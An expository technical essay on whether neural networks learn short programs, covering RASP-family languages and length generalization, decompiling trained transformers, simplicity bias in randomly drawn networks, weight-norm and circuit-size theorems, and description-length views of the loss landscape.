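A short rule for a task is not necessarily a short explanation of a network trained on it. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* discusses a contest in which Stephen Casper asked people to recover a secret labelling function from a transformer trained on its output. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn did not find code for the function and argued that finding it was not tractable. Although Casper's labels followed a rule, the transformer had not necessarily learned it.

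The 176-bit expression describes the task, but the 432-parameter network gives a different answer on 4.7% of lists. Recording these errors would take up to about 0.42 bits per list, so after about 33,000 lists the expression and the errors together would be longer than the network's weights. Any shorter description of exactly what the network computes must also reproduce its mistakes.

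## Program length in a transformer's own language

In Python, `sorted(x)` is nine characters long because the language comes with a sorting routine. A transformer has no such routine and has to sort using attention, which collects information from other positions, and feedforward layers, which process each position separately. Some of the gaps measured so far may therefore come from measuring program length in Python. One can test this by writing the same rules in a language that has only a transformer's operations.

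### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed such a language and called it RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Its `select` command compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. Together they correspond to an attention head. Commands that change each entry of a list separately correspond to a feedforward layer. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Reversing a string takes two lines:

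```
flip = select(indices, length-indices-1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", the first line pairs position 0 with position 2, position 1 with itself, and position 2 with position 0. The second line copies each letter to its paired position, which gives "yeh".

A compiler can turn a RASP program into transformer weights, but a short program does not guarantee a small network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need and much wider embeddings than trained ones.

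### The RASP-L conjecture

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) restricted RASP to operations they expected transformers to learn easily. In their version, RASP-L, values are small whole numbers, and a program can compare positions or move one step along but cannot add or halve positions. The reversal program above subtracts positions, which RASP-L also does not allow.

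*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer will probably extend to inputs longer than those in training if two conditions hold. A short RASP-L program must solve the task at every length, and the training examples must be varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fit only those examples. The paper proposes a possible mechanism, which is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. This is the minimum description length idea, with length measured in RASP-L.

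Four of the tasks have short RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, copying a string without repeated symbols, and sorting. Sorting takes one command, `kqv(x,x,x,gt,reduction='min')`, which picks the next larger number, much as the trained sorting transformers did. Networks generalized to longer inputs on all four tasks. In counting, networks trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers or more were almost perfect on sequences of 150.

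The researchers found no short program for addition, parity, or copying strings with repeated symbols, and networks failed to generalize to longer inputs on all three tasks. When no symbol repeats, a network can copy a string by finding the current symbol in the original and writing the symbol after it. When symbols repeat, it has to keep track of positions.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the format of some tasks to make the required program shorter or longer. For addition problems, they put the same letter before digits in the same column and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4+a3b7 with the answer b1a9. The letters let the network find the right digits without doing arithmetic on positions, and the reversed order let it work out each carry from the answer digit it had just written.

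| Task | Change of format | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | No better than chance at 5 or more extra symbols |
| | Letters, lowest digit first | Most runs perfect on 50-digit sums with the longest carries, after training on more than 40 digits |
| Parity | None | No better than chance at 5 or more extra symbols |
| | Letters and a written running parity | All runs perfect at 50 bits, after training on up to 40 |
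| | The last digit of the bits' sum, written first | No significant success |
| Most frequent symbol | None | Perfect at 10 or more extra symbols |
| | Intermediate results, written first | Much worse |

The last row is the most useful test because writing out intermediate results usually helps, but here it made the required program longer and performance fell.

When the highest digit comes first, addition needs a much longer RASP-L program that looks ahead for carries. In this order, labeling the digits with letters was enough for networks to solve random sums, but not sums with long carries. Networks also learned to solve those when the training examples included an even mix of carry lengths.

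In another experiment, a transformer had to report whether all 20 bits of a string were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a rule that checked only the first 15 would have fitted the data equally well. The network still gave the right answer when one of the last five was 0. A theory that ranks functions by polynomial degree predicts that it would learn the 15-bit rule instead. The 20-bit rule is shorter in RASP-L, but it is also shorter in Python, where it is `all(x)` rather than `all(x[:15])`. The result therefore supports a preference for short programs but doesn't favour RASP-L over Python. Zhou and colleagues report that multilayer perceptrons behave differently, which suggests that the preference depends on the architecture.

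### C-RASP and its tests

For the failed tasks, "no short program" meant only that the researchers could not write one. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) introduced C-RASP, a variant precise enough that researchers can prove no program exists for a task. At each position, a C-RASP program can count the earlier positions where some condition holds, and add, subtract and compare these counts. To check that brackets match, for example, it counts the opening and closing brackets so far and marks any position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. It accepts the string if no position is marked and the final counts are equal.

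*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length n, this learner chooses a transformer that is right on all inputs up to n/2 and has almost the smallest possible penalty. The penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, and the size and rank of the weights, but not with the network's width. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for large enough n the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to n, because a limit on the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms and each wrong one eventually fails on a training input. The same reasoning would apply to a learner that chose the shortest program. Ordinary training minimises neither the penalty nor program length, and the theorem gives no practical estimate of how large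 n must be.

Huang and colleagues tested transformers on 17 regular languages (those that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise). The transformers generalised from 50 symbols to 150 on the 13 languages that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. One failure is a counterexample to the original conjecture. The language contains strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. A RASP-L program only has to compare the positions of the last a and the last b, each of which takes one line to find with the RASP-L library. C-RASP can count the b's but cannot pick out the most recent one at an arbitrary distance, and Huang and colleagues proved that it has no program for this language. A defender of RASP-L could still argue that the training strings allowed some shorter program.

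In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found an efficient procedure that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 125 languages and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the languages with C-RASP programs and fell sharply on the others. For each language, they tried up to 1,000 random starts, stopping once five runs were perfect on test strings of up to 50 symbols. Their main results show the best of those runs, so they indicate which languages training can succeed on but don't measure how often it succeeds.

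Two of their examples show how C-RASP differs from ordinary program length. Strings in (ab+bbaa)* are built from the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in (ab+aabb)* are built from ab and aabb. Transformers generalize to longer strings on the first language but not the second, although a step-by-step machine needs five states for the first and only four for the second, not counting a state for rejected strings. In the first language, a program can track its position within a block using two differences between counts, both of which return to zero after every block. In the second, the partial blocks a and aab both contain one more a than b. To tell them apart, the program must determine whether the current block contains aa while ignoring all earlier blocks, which it cannot do by counting.

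### Turning trained networks back into programs

These tests examine only networks' outputs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for the programs inside the networks. They translated small trained transformers into a dialect of RASP, then deleted lines while requiring the program to match the network's complete answer on at least 90% of inputs. One four-layer network for finding the most frequent character became a program of 16,201,616 lines, of which only three were needed to meet this requirement.

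Training produced networks that generalized to longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages. The method worked for networks on all eight tasks and nine of the languages. It failed for the networks that did not generalize. Counting lines understates the programs' length, because a single line can contain a whole table. The sorting program, for instance, includes a score for every pair of numbers.

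Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turned recurrent networks into Python. Their method, MIPS, works as follows:

1. It searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right, with five random starts for each size.
2. It simplifies the weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, which leaves the output unchanged.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
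4. It searches for short formulas that turn each state and input into the next state and output, then puts them in a loop.

For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which represent two bits, the current answer digit and the carry. The resulting program is the addition method taught in school, and the researchers formally verified it for numbers of any length.

MIPS recovered correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had excluded tasks that the networks could not learn perfectly, so the other 30 failures occurred in extracting the program. In some, noise or nonlinearity distorted the clusters, and a few wrong entries in a table were enough to make the search for a formula fail. In others, such as finding the majority, the network stored a continuous quantity that has no discrete clusters. The method succeeded on running sums modulo 3 but on none of those modulo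 4 to 8.

The second step shows where some of the extra length comes from. For the sum of the last five numbers, the program extracted without this step had starting values such as 198 and 483 and updates such as `b-c-d-e+x+480`, while the program extracted with it stored the last five numbers and added them. Michaud and colleagues suggest that networks use messy coordinates because these far outnumber simple ones and later layers can read them just as easily. As with the random frequencies in modular addition, the extra length specifies an arbitrary choice. But because MIPS looks for the smallest network that works, its results don't show that larger networks contain equally short programs.

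### Shortcuts for finite-state machines

A finite-state machine is a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. A short loop can run it, but a one-pass transformer has no loops. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that shallow, parallel computations can commonly replace the loop and reports that gradient descent finds them.

One kind of shortcut combines symbols in pairs. The effect of two successive symbols is a map from old states to new ones, so one layer can combine neighbouring symbols, the next can combine those pairs, and ten layers cover 1,024 symbols. Some machines allow even shallower solutions. A network can compute parity by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd, but it may not learn to handle totals larger than any in training. Zhou and colleagues describe such shortcuts as brittle on unfamiliar inputs.

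*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found two algorithms in language models that had to combine a long series of permutations. One combines neighbouring permutations in stages, much like the pairing method. The other first computes whether the result takes an even or odd number of swaps, which needs only a fixed number of layers, and then finds the remaining information in stages. For five items, the even-or-odd step supplies 1 of the 6.9 bits that identify the result. Some models learn the second algorithm even though it probably has the longer description, since it needs an extra procedure.

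### How much of the gap depends on the language

For sorting and finding the most frequent symbol, most of the gap in length between the rule and the network's algorithm disappears when both are written in RASP. The network's weights still take far more bits than the program. Three lines of RASP take roughly 1,000 bits, while one standard transformer layer of width 256 has about 786,000 weights, or 25 million bits at 32 bits each. Similarly, in modular addition, the lack of a sine operation explained only a factor of about four in a 500-fold gap.

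The core of RASP-L can be written in about forty lines of Python, so a program in RASP-L is at most about forty lines shorter than its shortest Python equivalent. There is no limit on how much longer a program can be in RASP-L than in Python. The invariance theorem applies only to general-purpose languages, and RASP-L and C-RASP have no loops. Parity, for example, takes one line in Python, but Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can compute it.

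This freedom to choose a language risks making the argument circular, because a researcher could make every result fit by adding a command for each task that networks learn and removing one for each task they don't. Zhou and colleagues chose their restrictions partly with learnability in mind and concede that some "may seem somewhat contrived".

The later tests are less open to this objection. The procedure of Yang, Veseli and colleagues assesses a language without using any training results. The operations also depend on the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) adds loops to RASP-L, which allows programs for copying, parity and addition, and finds that transformers with matching loops generalize to longer inputs better than the alternatives tested.

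However, these tests mostly check whether a program exists, not whether training selects the shortest one. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn, because a large network with random weights starts out mixing many computations chaotically. There is some evidence that program length matters, since networks learned addition faster with the lowest digit first, an order that has a shorter RASP-L program. For restricted versions of C-RASP, Zetzsche and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to guarantee success on longer inputs can grow exponentially with the size of the smallest program.

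## Which functions randomly chosen networks compute

An untrained network may already be more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones. To test this, researchers draw all the weights at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat this millions of times. A function that comes up often takes up a large region of the space of possible weights, and gradient descent may be more likely to end in a large region than in a small one.

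### Counting functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study the map from a network's weights to the function the network computes. P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f.

Their network takes seven bits as input, has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and outputs one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a truth table of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ such tables. The researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them.

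In a sample of ten billion draws, some functions appeared repeatedly, which almost certainly would not have happened if every function were equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), which is 1.1% for the most common and about one in 89,000 for the thousandth. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

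The common functions were also simple. The researchers used a Lempel-Ziv score, based on a compression method, as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. To compute it, they wrote the 128 answers as a string, cut the string into pieces that had not occurred before, and counted the pieces. The score is that count, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times log₂ 128 = 7. A score of 84 means about 12 pieces, while a constant function scores 7. No function with a high probability had a high score.

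This score depends on the order of the inputs, which is not a property of the function. But probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures of how sensitive the function is to changes in its input.

### A bound in one direction

There is a general reason to expect common functions to be simple. Suppose one gives every function a code name, with short names for the common functions and long names for the rare ones. A good code needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits to name f. The name, together with a description of the network and of how to draw its weights, is enough to reconstruct f. So K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant, and a common function must have a short description. Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis had turned this reasoning into a bound for practical use:

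P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

Here K(f) is the compression score, and a and b depend on the network but not on f.

A simple function can be arbitrarily rare without violating the bound, which only limits how common a complex function can be. For example, a very short program can return its input unchanged, but a fully connected network needs a separate connection for each bit to do this, and random weights will rarely produce all of them.

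A common objection is that the bound is nearly trivial. It would hold for a model that could compute only constant functions, or only linear ones. It even holds when all 2¹²⁸ functions are equally likely, because each then has probability 2⁻¹²⁸ and no 128-bit truth table needs a description much longer than 128 bits. The constant is also a problem for networks with only seven inputs. A program that defines the network takes at least a few hundred bits, more than any of the truth tables, so the strict version of the argument rules out almost nothing.

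Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory proves only that any bias in a map will follow the bound, not that the map is biased. The case for a simplicity bias therefore rests on measurements.

### How probability is spread over complexity

The most informative measurement comes from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025). The networks again had seven inputs, but used ten layers and tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. The researchers drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution and varied its width, σ.

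The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, so every level of complexity gets about the same total share of the draws. The researchers found nearly this pattern at σ = 1. This result answers much of the objection, because a model limited to constant functions would put all its probability at the lowest level, while a model that gave every function equal probability would put nearly all of it at the highest. It still doesn't show that each simple function is common, since a few functions could account for most of a level's share.

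A small change in how fast P(f) falls with K can upset this balance. If P(f) fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions with K = 130 would together be about a thousand times as likely as those with K = 30. Something similar happened at σ = 8. The simplest functions were still an estimated 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that they made up most of the draws.

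Large weights have this effect because they make a deep tanh network chaotic, so small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs. The 2023 preprint of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* includes a proof that all functions are equally likely in the fully chaotic limit.

### Trained networks compared with random ones

Random networks' bias toward certain functions matters for this comparison only if training preserves it. Training would preserve it if gradient descent produced the same distribution over functions as drawing networks at random and discarding every one that gets a training example wrong.

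Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on the task of telling odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained a network on 10,000 images a million times from different random starts, stopping each time as soon as it fitted the training images, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They counted each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers as a function. Finding random networks that fit 10,000 images would take impossibly long, so they sampled instead from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches infinitely wide random networks.

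Training and sampling both put 90% of their probability on the same few tens of functions. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the probability under training and 99.96% under sampling. The average test error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for sampling. Agreement was similar for images of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD.

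The two methods agree, but in less detail than 913 matching functions suggest. The researchers also found that each test image has its own probability of being misclassified, and that errors on different images are nearly independent. The probability of a whole set of answers then follows from at most 100 error rates, so the main finding is that both methods tend to misclassify the same images.

There are also exceptions:

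- With cross-entropy loss the match was looser, possibly because the sampling side then needed a further approximation.
- An idealised form of gradient descent, for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, missed functions that made up about a third of the probability under SGD.
- Changing the batch size shifted the distribution under Adam, though a change in learning rate could compensate.
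- On Boolean functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues could not get plain SGD to fit the training data and had to use Adam or a variant that concentrates on the hardest examples. The match became much worse when they assumed a narrower distribution of weights for the random networks.

In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) connects the breakdown of the match with feature learning, in which training substantially changes how the network represents its inputs. This is a serious limitation for algorithmic tasks, because the modular-addition networks build their circles during training. They also memorise their training pairs first, so a comparison that stops at the first perfect fit would measure a function that further training replaces. On the digit images, the match still held after 64 further passes through the data, but those networks already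 generalised when they first fitted it.

The 2025 experiments on Boolean functions show more directly that the preference affects what training finds. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, so 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data. When the target was simple, networks that started with σ = 1 made far fewer errors on the other inputs than those that started with σ = 8. The σ = 1 networks tended to learn functions simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks tended to learn more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

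They also predicted the complexity of the learned functions without training any networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.1 and m = 64, this is about 0.12%, so functions that are wrong on a tenth of inputs must be hundreds of times as common as the target among random draws to be as likely a result. They multiplied the probability of fitting the examples by the share of random draws at each level of complexity, and the resulting distributions were close to those of the trained networks for both values of σ.

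A referee objected in the published *Peer Review File* that nobody uses networks with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units. The researchers replied that the network can still express all 2¹²⁸ functions and easily overfit, which is the puzzle they wanted to study, and that infinitely wide networks gave similar results. They also found that errors on two standard image datasets rose with σ and with depth. But the paper suggests that much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from inductive biases that the optimiser adds.

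### Activation functions and layers

With ReLU units, σ made hardly any difference. Doubling all the weights and offsets of a ReLU layer only doubles its output, while doubling them in a tanh layer makes its steps steeper.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared many designs in this way. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs, and measured how quickly the output varied across the grid and how well it compressed. ReLU networks computed simple functions at any depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, kept functions simple at any depth. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention does, made functions more complex, while changing the width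 had no effect.

The researchers also built a network with no preference between slowly and quickly varying functions. Its output looks like white noise when its weights are random. Gradient descent can train it, but they call it practically useless. They conclude that the preference for simplicity comes from particular components and is not a property of neural networks in general.

Simplicity here mostly means smoothness. Smooth functions have short descriptions, but so do many functions that are not smooth. Teney and colleagues give modular arithmetic as an example of a complex function. The expression (a+b)%113 takes only 72 bits to write, but its value jumps whenever the sum wraps around. This fits Huang and Li's earlier finding that networks with sine units learned modular sums better than networks with ReLUs.

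### Features and the two-part code

Smoothness and compression scores give little information about how a network trades off simplicity against accuracy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks make this trade-off in line with the minimum description length principle. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large. Each image contained three clues: the shape of the digit, a colour that partly matched the answer, and a watermark that was highly informative but required memorising many patterns.

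If a model that uses shape takes 2,000 more bits to describe than one that uses colour but saves 0.2 bits per example, a learner that minimises the two-part sum will switch from colour to shape at 10,000 examples. The researchers calculated such switching points for many versions of the task and compared them with the dataset sizes at which trained networks changed which clue they relied on most. The correlation was 0.976. Unlike the ideal learner, which switches all at once, the networks changed gradually.

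This is strong evidence for the trade-off but weaker evidence about description length. Marty and colleagues measured a model's complexity with a prequential code, in which a clue adds little complexity if the network learns it from few examples. So how fast a network learns each clue alone predicts which clue it will use when it has all of them. A rule such as parity, which has a very short program but which networks learn slowly, would count as complex.

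### The shortest "or of ands"

The relevant measure of simplicity is known exactly in one special case. Mingard studied a two-layer network whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit computes an "and" of some inputs or their negations. For example, a unit with weight 1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂ switches on only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The output is the "or" of the hidden units, or the negation of that "or". Apart from the order of the units, every such network corresponds to exactly one formula, whose length is the number of non-zero weights in the first layer. The smallest first-layer norm of any such network that computes a given function is therefore the length of the function's shortest formula.

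Randomly drawn networks generally computed functions with short formulas much more often than other functions. But parities were far rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length, so the bound is one-sided even when the measure of simplicity fits the network perfectly.

Full parity of seven bits is an extreme case. It takes one line of Python, but its shortest formula has 64 "ands" of seven inputs each, or 448 terms, the most that any seven-input function needs. To compute it with 128 hidden units, the size Mingard trained, a network would need every connected unit to involve all seven inputs in a combination with the right parity. A random unit has about a 3% chance of either meeting this condition or having no connections and dropping out. The probability that all 128 do so is about 10⁻¹⁹⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for each function if all functions were equally likely.

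Gradient descent cannot change weights in whole steps, so Mingard trained these networks with a random search that tends to accept changes that reduce the error. With weight decay, the search learned the parity of four bits from part of the truth table and found the shortest formula, which has eight "ands" and 32 terms. Weight decay could not make up for the rarity of parities of more than four bits among random networks. It penalizes length here because the weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the sum of their squares equals the number of connections. It did not work as a length penalty in the counting networks of Abudy and colleagues, where weights could take many values.

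### Simple functions with long weights

P(f) is the total probability of all weight settings that compute f, whatever algorithm they use. A high P(f) therefore does not show whether a typical network computes f by a short procedure or by a large collection of partial rules.

That randomly chosen networks often compute simple functions suggests that their weights do not have short descriptions. The first seven-input network has 2,001 parameters, or about 64,000 bits at 32 bits each. If 1% of random draws compute a certain function, then knowing that a network computes it shortens the description of the weights by only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. Simple functions are common because they leave many details of the weights free, and a full description of a randomly chosen network still has to include those details.

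Without weight decay, Mingard's networks also learned simple functions with formulas much longer than necessary. The search could still learn parities of up to four bits, but the number of non-zero weights stayed high and was almost the same regardless of how many bits the parity depended on.

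## Weight norm, loss-landscape geometry and the path of training

Random draws show which functions are common among networks, but training minimises an objective step by step. Whether it ends at a short description depends on where the objective's minimum lies and whether gradient descent reaches it.

### The smallest weights that compute a function

Musat's theorem links the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f to the smallest weight norm among networks that compute f. It covers looped transformers that can run any program and whose weights are whole multiples of a smallest step δ. The sum of the squared weights, divided by δ², is at least the number of non-zero weights, and it equals that number if every non-zero weight is δ or −δ. Musat proves that the smallest value of this quantity among all such networks that compute f, divided by K(f)/log₂K(f), approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

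One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has k non-zero weights. Neurons whose incoming weights are all zero do nothing, and removing them leaves weight matrices with at most about k rows and columns. A program can then list the non-zero weights, using log₂k bits for each weight's column and, if the norm is small, only a few more bits on average for its row and value. A fixed simulator followed by this list is a program for f of roughly k log₂k bits. K(f) cannot be larger than that, so k cannot be much smaller than K(f)/log₂K(f).

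The other half turns a program into a network. Musat stores the shortest program for f, which is n bits long, in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros of a square matrix. A small circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time. One counter picks the column, and another picks the row by subtracting δ from all the other rows, which ReLU then sets to zero. The network then runs the program on a simulated universal machine. The non-zero entries can be placed in so many ways that each one carries nearly log₂n bits when n is very large, so about n/log₂n of them are enough to store the program.

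The quantities converge slowly. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂K is about 50,000, but the matrix in the proof has 2,518 rows and about 375,000 non-zero entries, not counting the weights of the simulated machine. The rules for addition, parity and sorting take at most a few hundred bits, so this fixed overhead would be far larger than the program. For the 72-bit expression (a+b)%113, the formula gives 12 non-zero weights, which isn't useful for understanding a real network.

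Musat also shows that training with weight decay can have nearly the same optimum as the minimum description length sum if the penalty has the right strength. Each unit of norm must add about as many bits as a non-zero weight takes in the list, which is log₂ of the total description length, or about 20 bits for a total of a million. The right strength therefore depends on the length of the best description, which nobody can compute in general. Musat also guarantees only that the ratio of the two lengths approaches 1, so the difference in bits may keep growing.

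The theorem does not extend from the best network to random ones. When the weights of ever larger looped networks are drawn independently, networks with a small norm almost never appear if the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, and almost no network ever outputs anything if that number stays finite. The probabilities of functions also cannot fall exponentially with their norm. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, but their norm is only about K/log₂K, so the probabilities would add up to infinity. Musat calls these findings partial, since random networks with large norms might still favour simple functions, as the small networks without loops did.

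### Small circuits and shortest networks

Circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function, is a more natural measure than program length for networks without loops. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates circuit size to the weights of residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Jacot's measure adds up the absolute values of the weights, each multiplied by roughly how strongly the output depends on it. When the total is small, deleting most connections barely changes the output, and the remaining ones can be translated into a small circuit. Conversely, Jacot builds networks with a low total from small circuits.

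Because the two translations don't quite match, minimising the measure guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible size. A function that needs 1,000 gates might therefore get a circuit with a million. The result also requires the function to be fairly smooth.

Jacot also studies the search for small circuits, for which no known algorithm does much better than brute force. He considers the "Harder than Monte Carlo" regime, in which halving the permitted error can multiply the size of the circuit needed by more than four. There, an average of many simple functions is itself almost as simple, because one can approximate it by sampling some of the functions and using many rough circuits and a few precise ones. This makes the set of simple functions approximately convex, and in a convex problem every local minimum is also a global minimum.

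Gradient descent might find nearly minimal circuits, but Jacot has not proved that it does. One measure has a proven link to circuits, but it is hard to differentiate and not exactly convex. A simpler version is convex over functions but lacks this proven link. Weight decay penalises a different quantity, the sum of squared weights.

Even a minimal circuit can be far from the shortest program. Jacot notes that the two differ most when a program's running time is much greater than its length. Euclid's algorithm, for example, is a short loop, but a circuit for it needs separate gates for every division the loop might carry out.

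If someone could find the shortest network that fits the training data, it would generalise well on tasks with short programs. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove this for a small programming language with loops, conditions and whole-number arithmetic. They translate each program into a ReLU network and encode it by writing repeated layers once, along with the number of repetitions.

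The proof relies on counting. There are at most about 2^s networks with descriptions of s bits, and a network that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)^n. Once n is well above s/ε, any network with that description length and error rate is unlikely to fit all the examples. For checking whether a number up to N is prime, this limits the error rate to a constant times (ln N)/n. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "no" already has an error rate of about 1/ln N. The guarantee is therefore informative only when n is well above (ln N)², which is about 190 for numbers up to a million.

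A network with a short description can still be too large to build. The translation repeats each loop's layers as many times as the largest value any variable can take. The prime checker has three nested loops and multiplies numbers, so for inputs up to 1,000 the innermost layers appear about 10¹⁸ times.

### A short solution that training misses

Shaw and colleagues designed a training objective for transformers that includes the length of the model's description. They call an objective "asymptotically optimal" if its best solution compresses any dataset as well as any other two-part code, up to a constant, as the transformer gets more layers and a longer input. To prove that such objectives exist, they build a transformer that acts as an interpreter and stores a program in extra symbols placed before the input. The code gives this network a description the same length as the program.

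Gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly, so the practical version gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. The number of bits needed to encode a weight depends on how far its distribution is from a prior that it shares with other weights. A weight that can take almost any value without harming the predictions needs almost no bits. The prior is a mixture of several bell curves, and placing narrow curves at a few values that many weights share can reduce the bits needed to encode those weights.

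They tested the objective on parity, using weights from a compiler as one starting point.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Bits for the training answers | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction error only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

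All three networks answered every training example correctly. The compiled solution's total is about 3,200 times smaller than the total for the network trained from random weights, so it is far better under the objective, but the optimiser didn't find it. For the counting languages, by contrast, Abudy and colleagues found that other networks scored better than the exact recurrent ones under the usual objectives.

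To look for the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to copy its input. Training from random weights again did much worse than a solution set by hand. After this training, the curves in the learned prior had merged into a single broad one, whereas the hand-set solution had several narrow ones. With one broad curve, moving weights toward shared values gains little, which may be why training stays there. The researchers present this as one likely cause and suggest trying other optimisers or codes.

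Where a network stores its program also affects how well a code can compress the network. In the construction that Shaw and colleagues describe, storing the program in the hidden layers instead of the extra input symbols requires a number of weights that grows with the square of the program's length. The weight matrices are highly structured, but their rank also grows with the program's length, so low-rank approximation, which DeMoss and colleagues used in their grokking experiments, would not compress them much.

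### How much of weight space lies near a solution

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses the shape of the loss around a solution to work out how precisely its weights need to be set. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means that a relatively large region of weight space works almost as well as the solution.

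If moving a weight by w raises the loss in proportion to w², the range of values that keeps the increase below ε is proportional to ε^½, and the weight contributes ½ to λ. With d such weights, λ is d/2. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues connect λ with description length. A region that fills a fraction V of weight space takes log₂(1/V) bits to specify, and n training examples justify a tolerance ε of about 1/n. Specifying the solution therefore takes about λ log₂n bits.

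| How the loss changes with a weight | Contribution to λ | Bits with a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rises as w² | ½ | 10 |
| Rises as w⁴ | ¼ | 5 |
| Does not change | 0 | 0 |

The researchers tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by rounding the weights to coarser grids until the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with a larger estimated λ needed a finer grid to stay within that limit, and the relation was roughly linear over much of training. The estimated λ and the required fineness both increased during training, so these models became harder to compress, unlike the networks that shrank while grokking. The estimates of λ depend on the method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

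λ log₂n is a description length under a particular code, in which solutions with more room around them get shorter names. It leaves out constants that do not grow with n, and for rules of a few dozen bits those constants could easily outweigh it. λ also depends on which inputs the network sees, whereas K(f) does not.

The coefficient λ can even favour the longer of two programs. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study a universal machine that reads a program's code from a tape and sometimes misreads a symbol. The probability of misreading a symbol, w, acts as a weight, and the loss grows as the square of the probability of a wrong answer. If a single misreading can spoil the answer, the loss rises as w² and the symbol contributes up to ½ to λ. If the program can recover from any single misreading, a wrong answer requires two misreadings, so the loss rises only as w⁴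 and the symbol contributes at most ¼.

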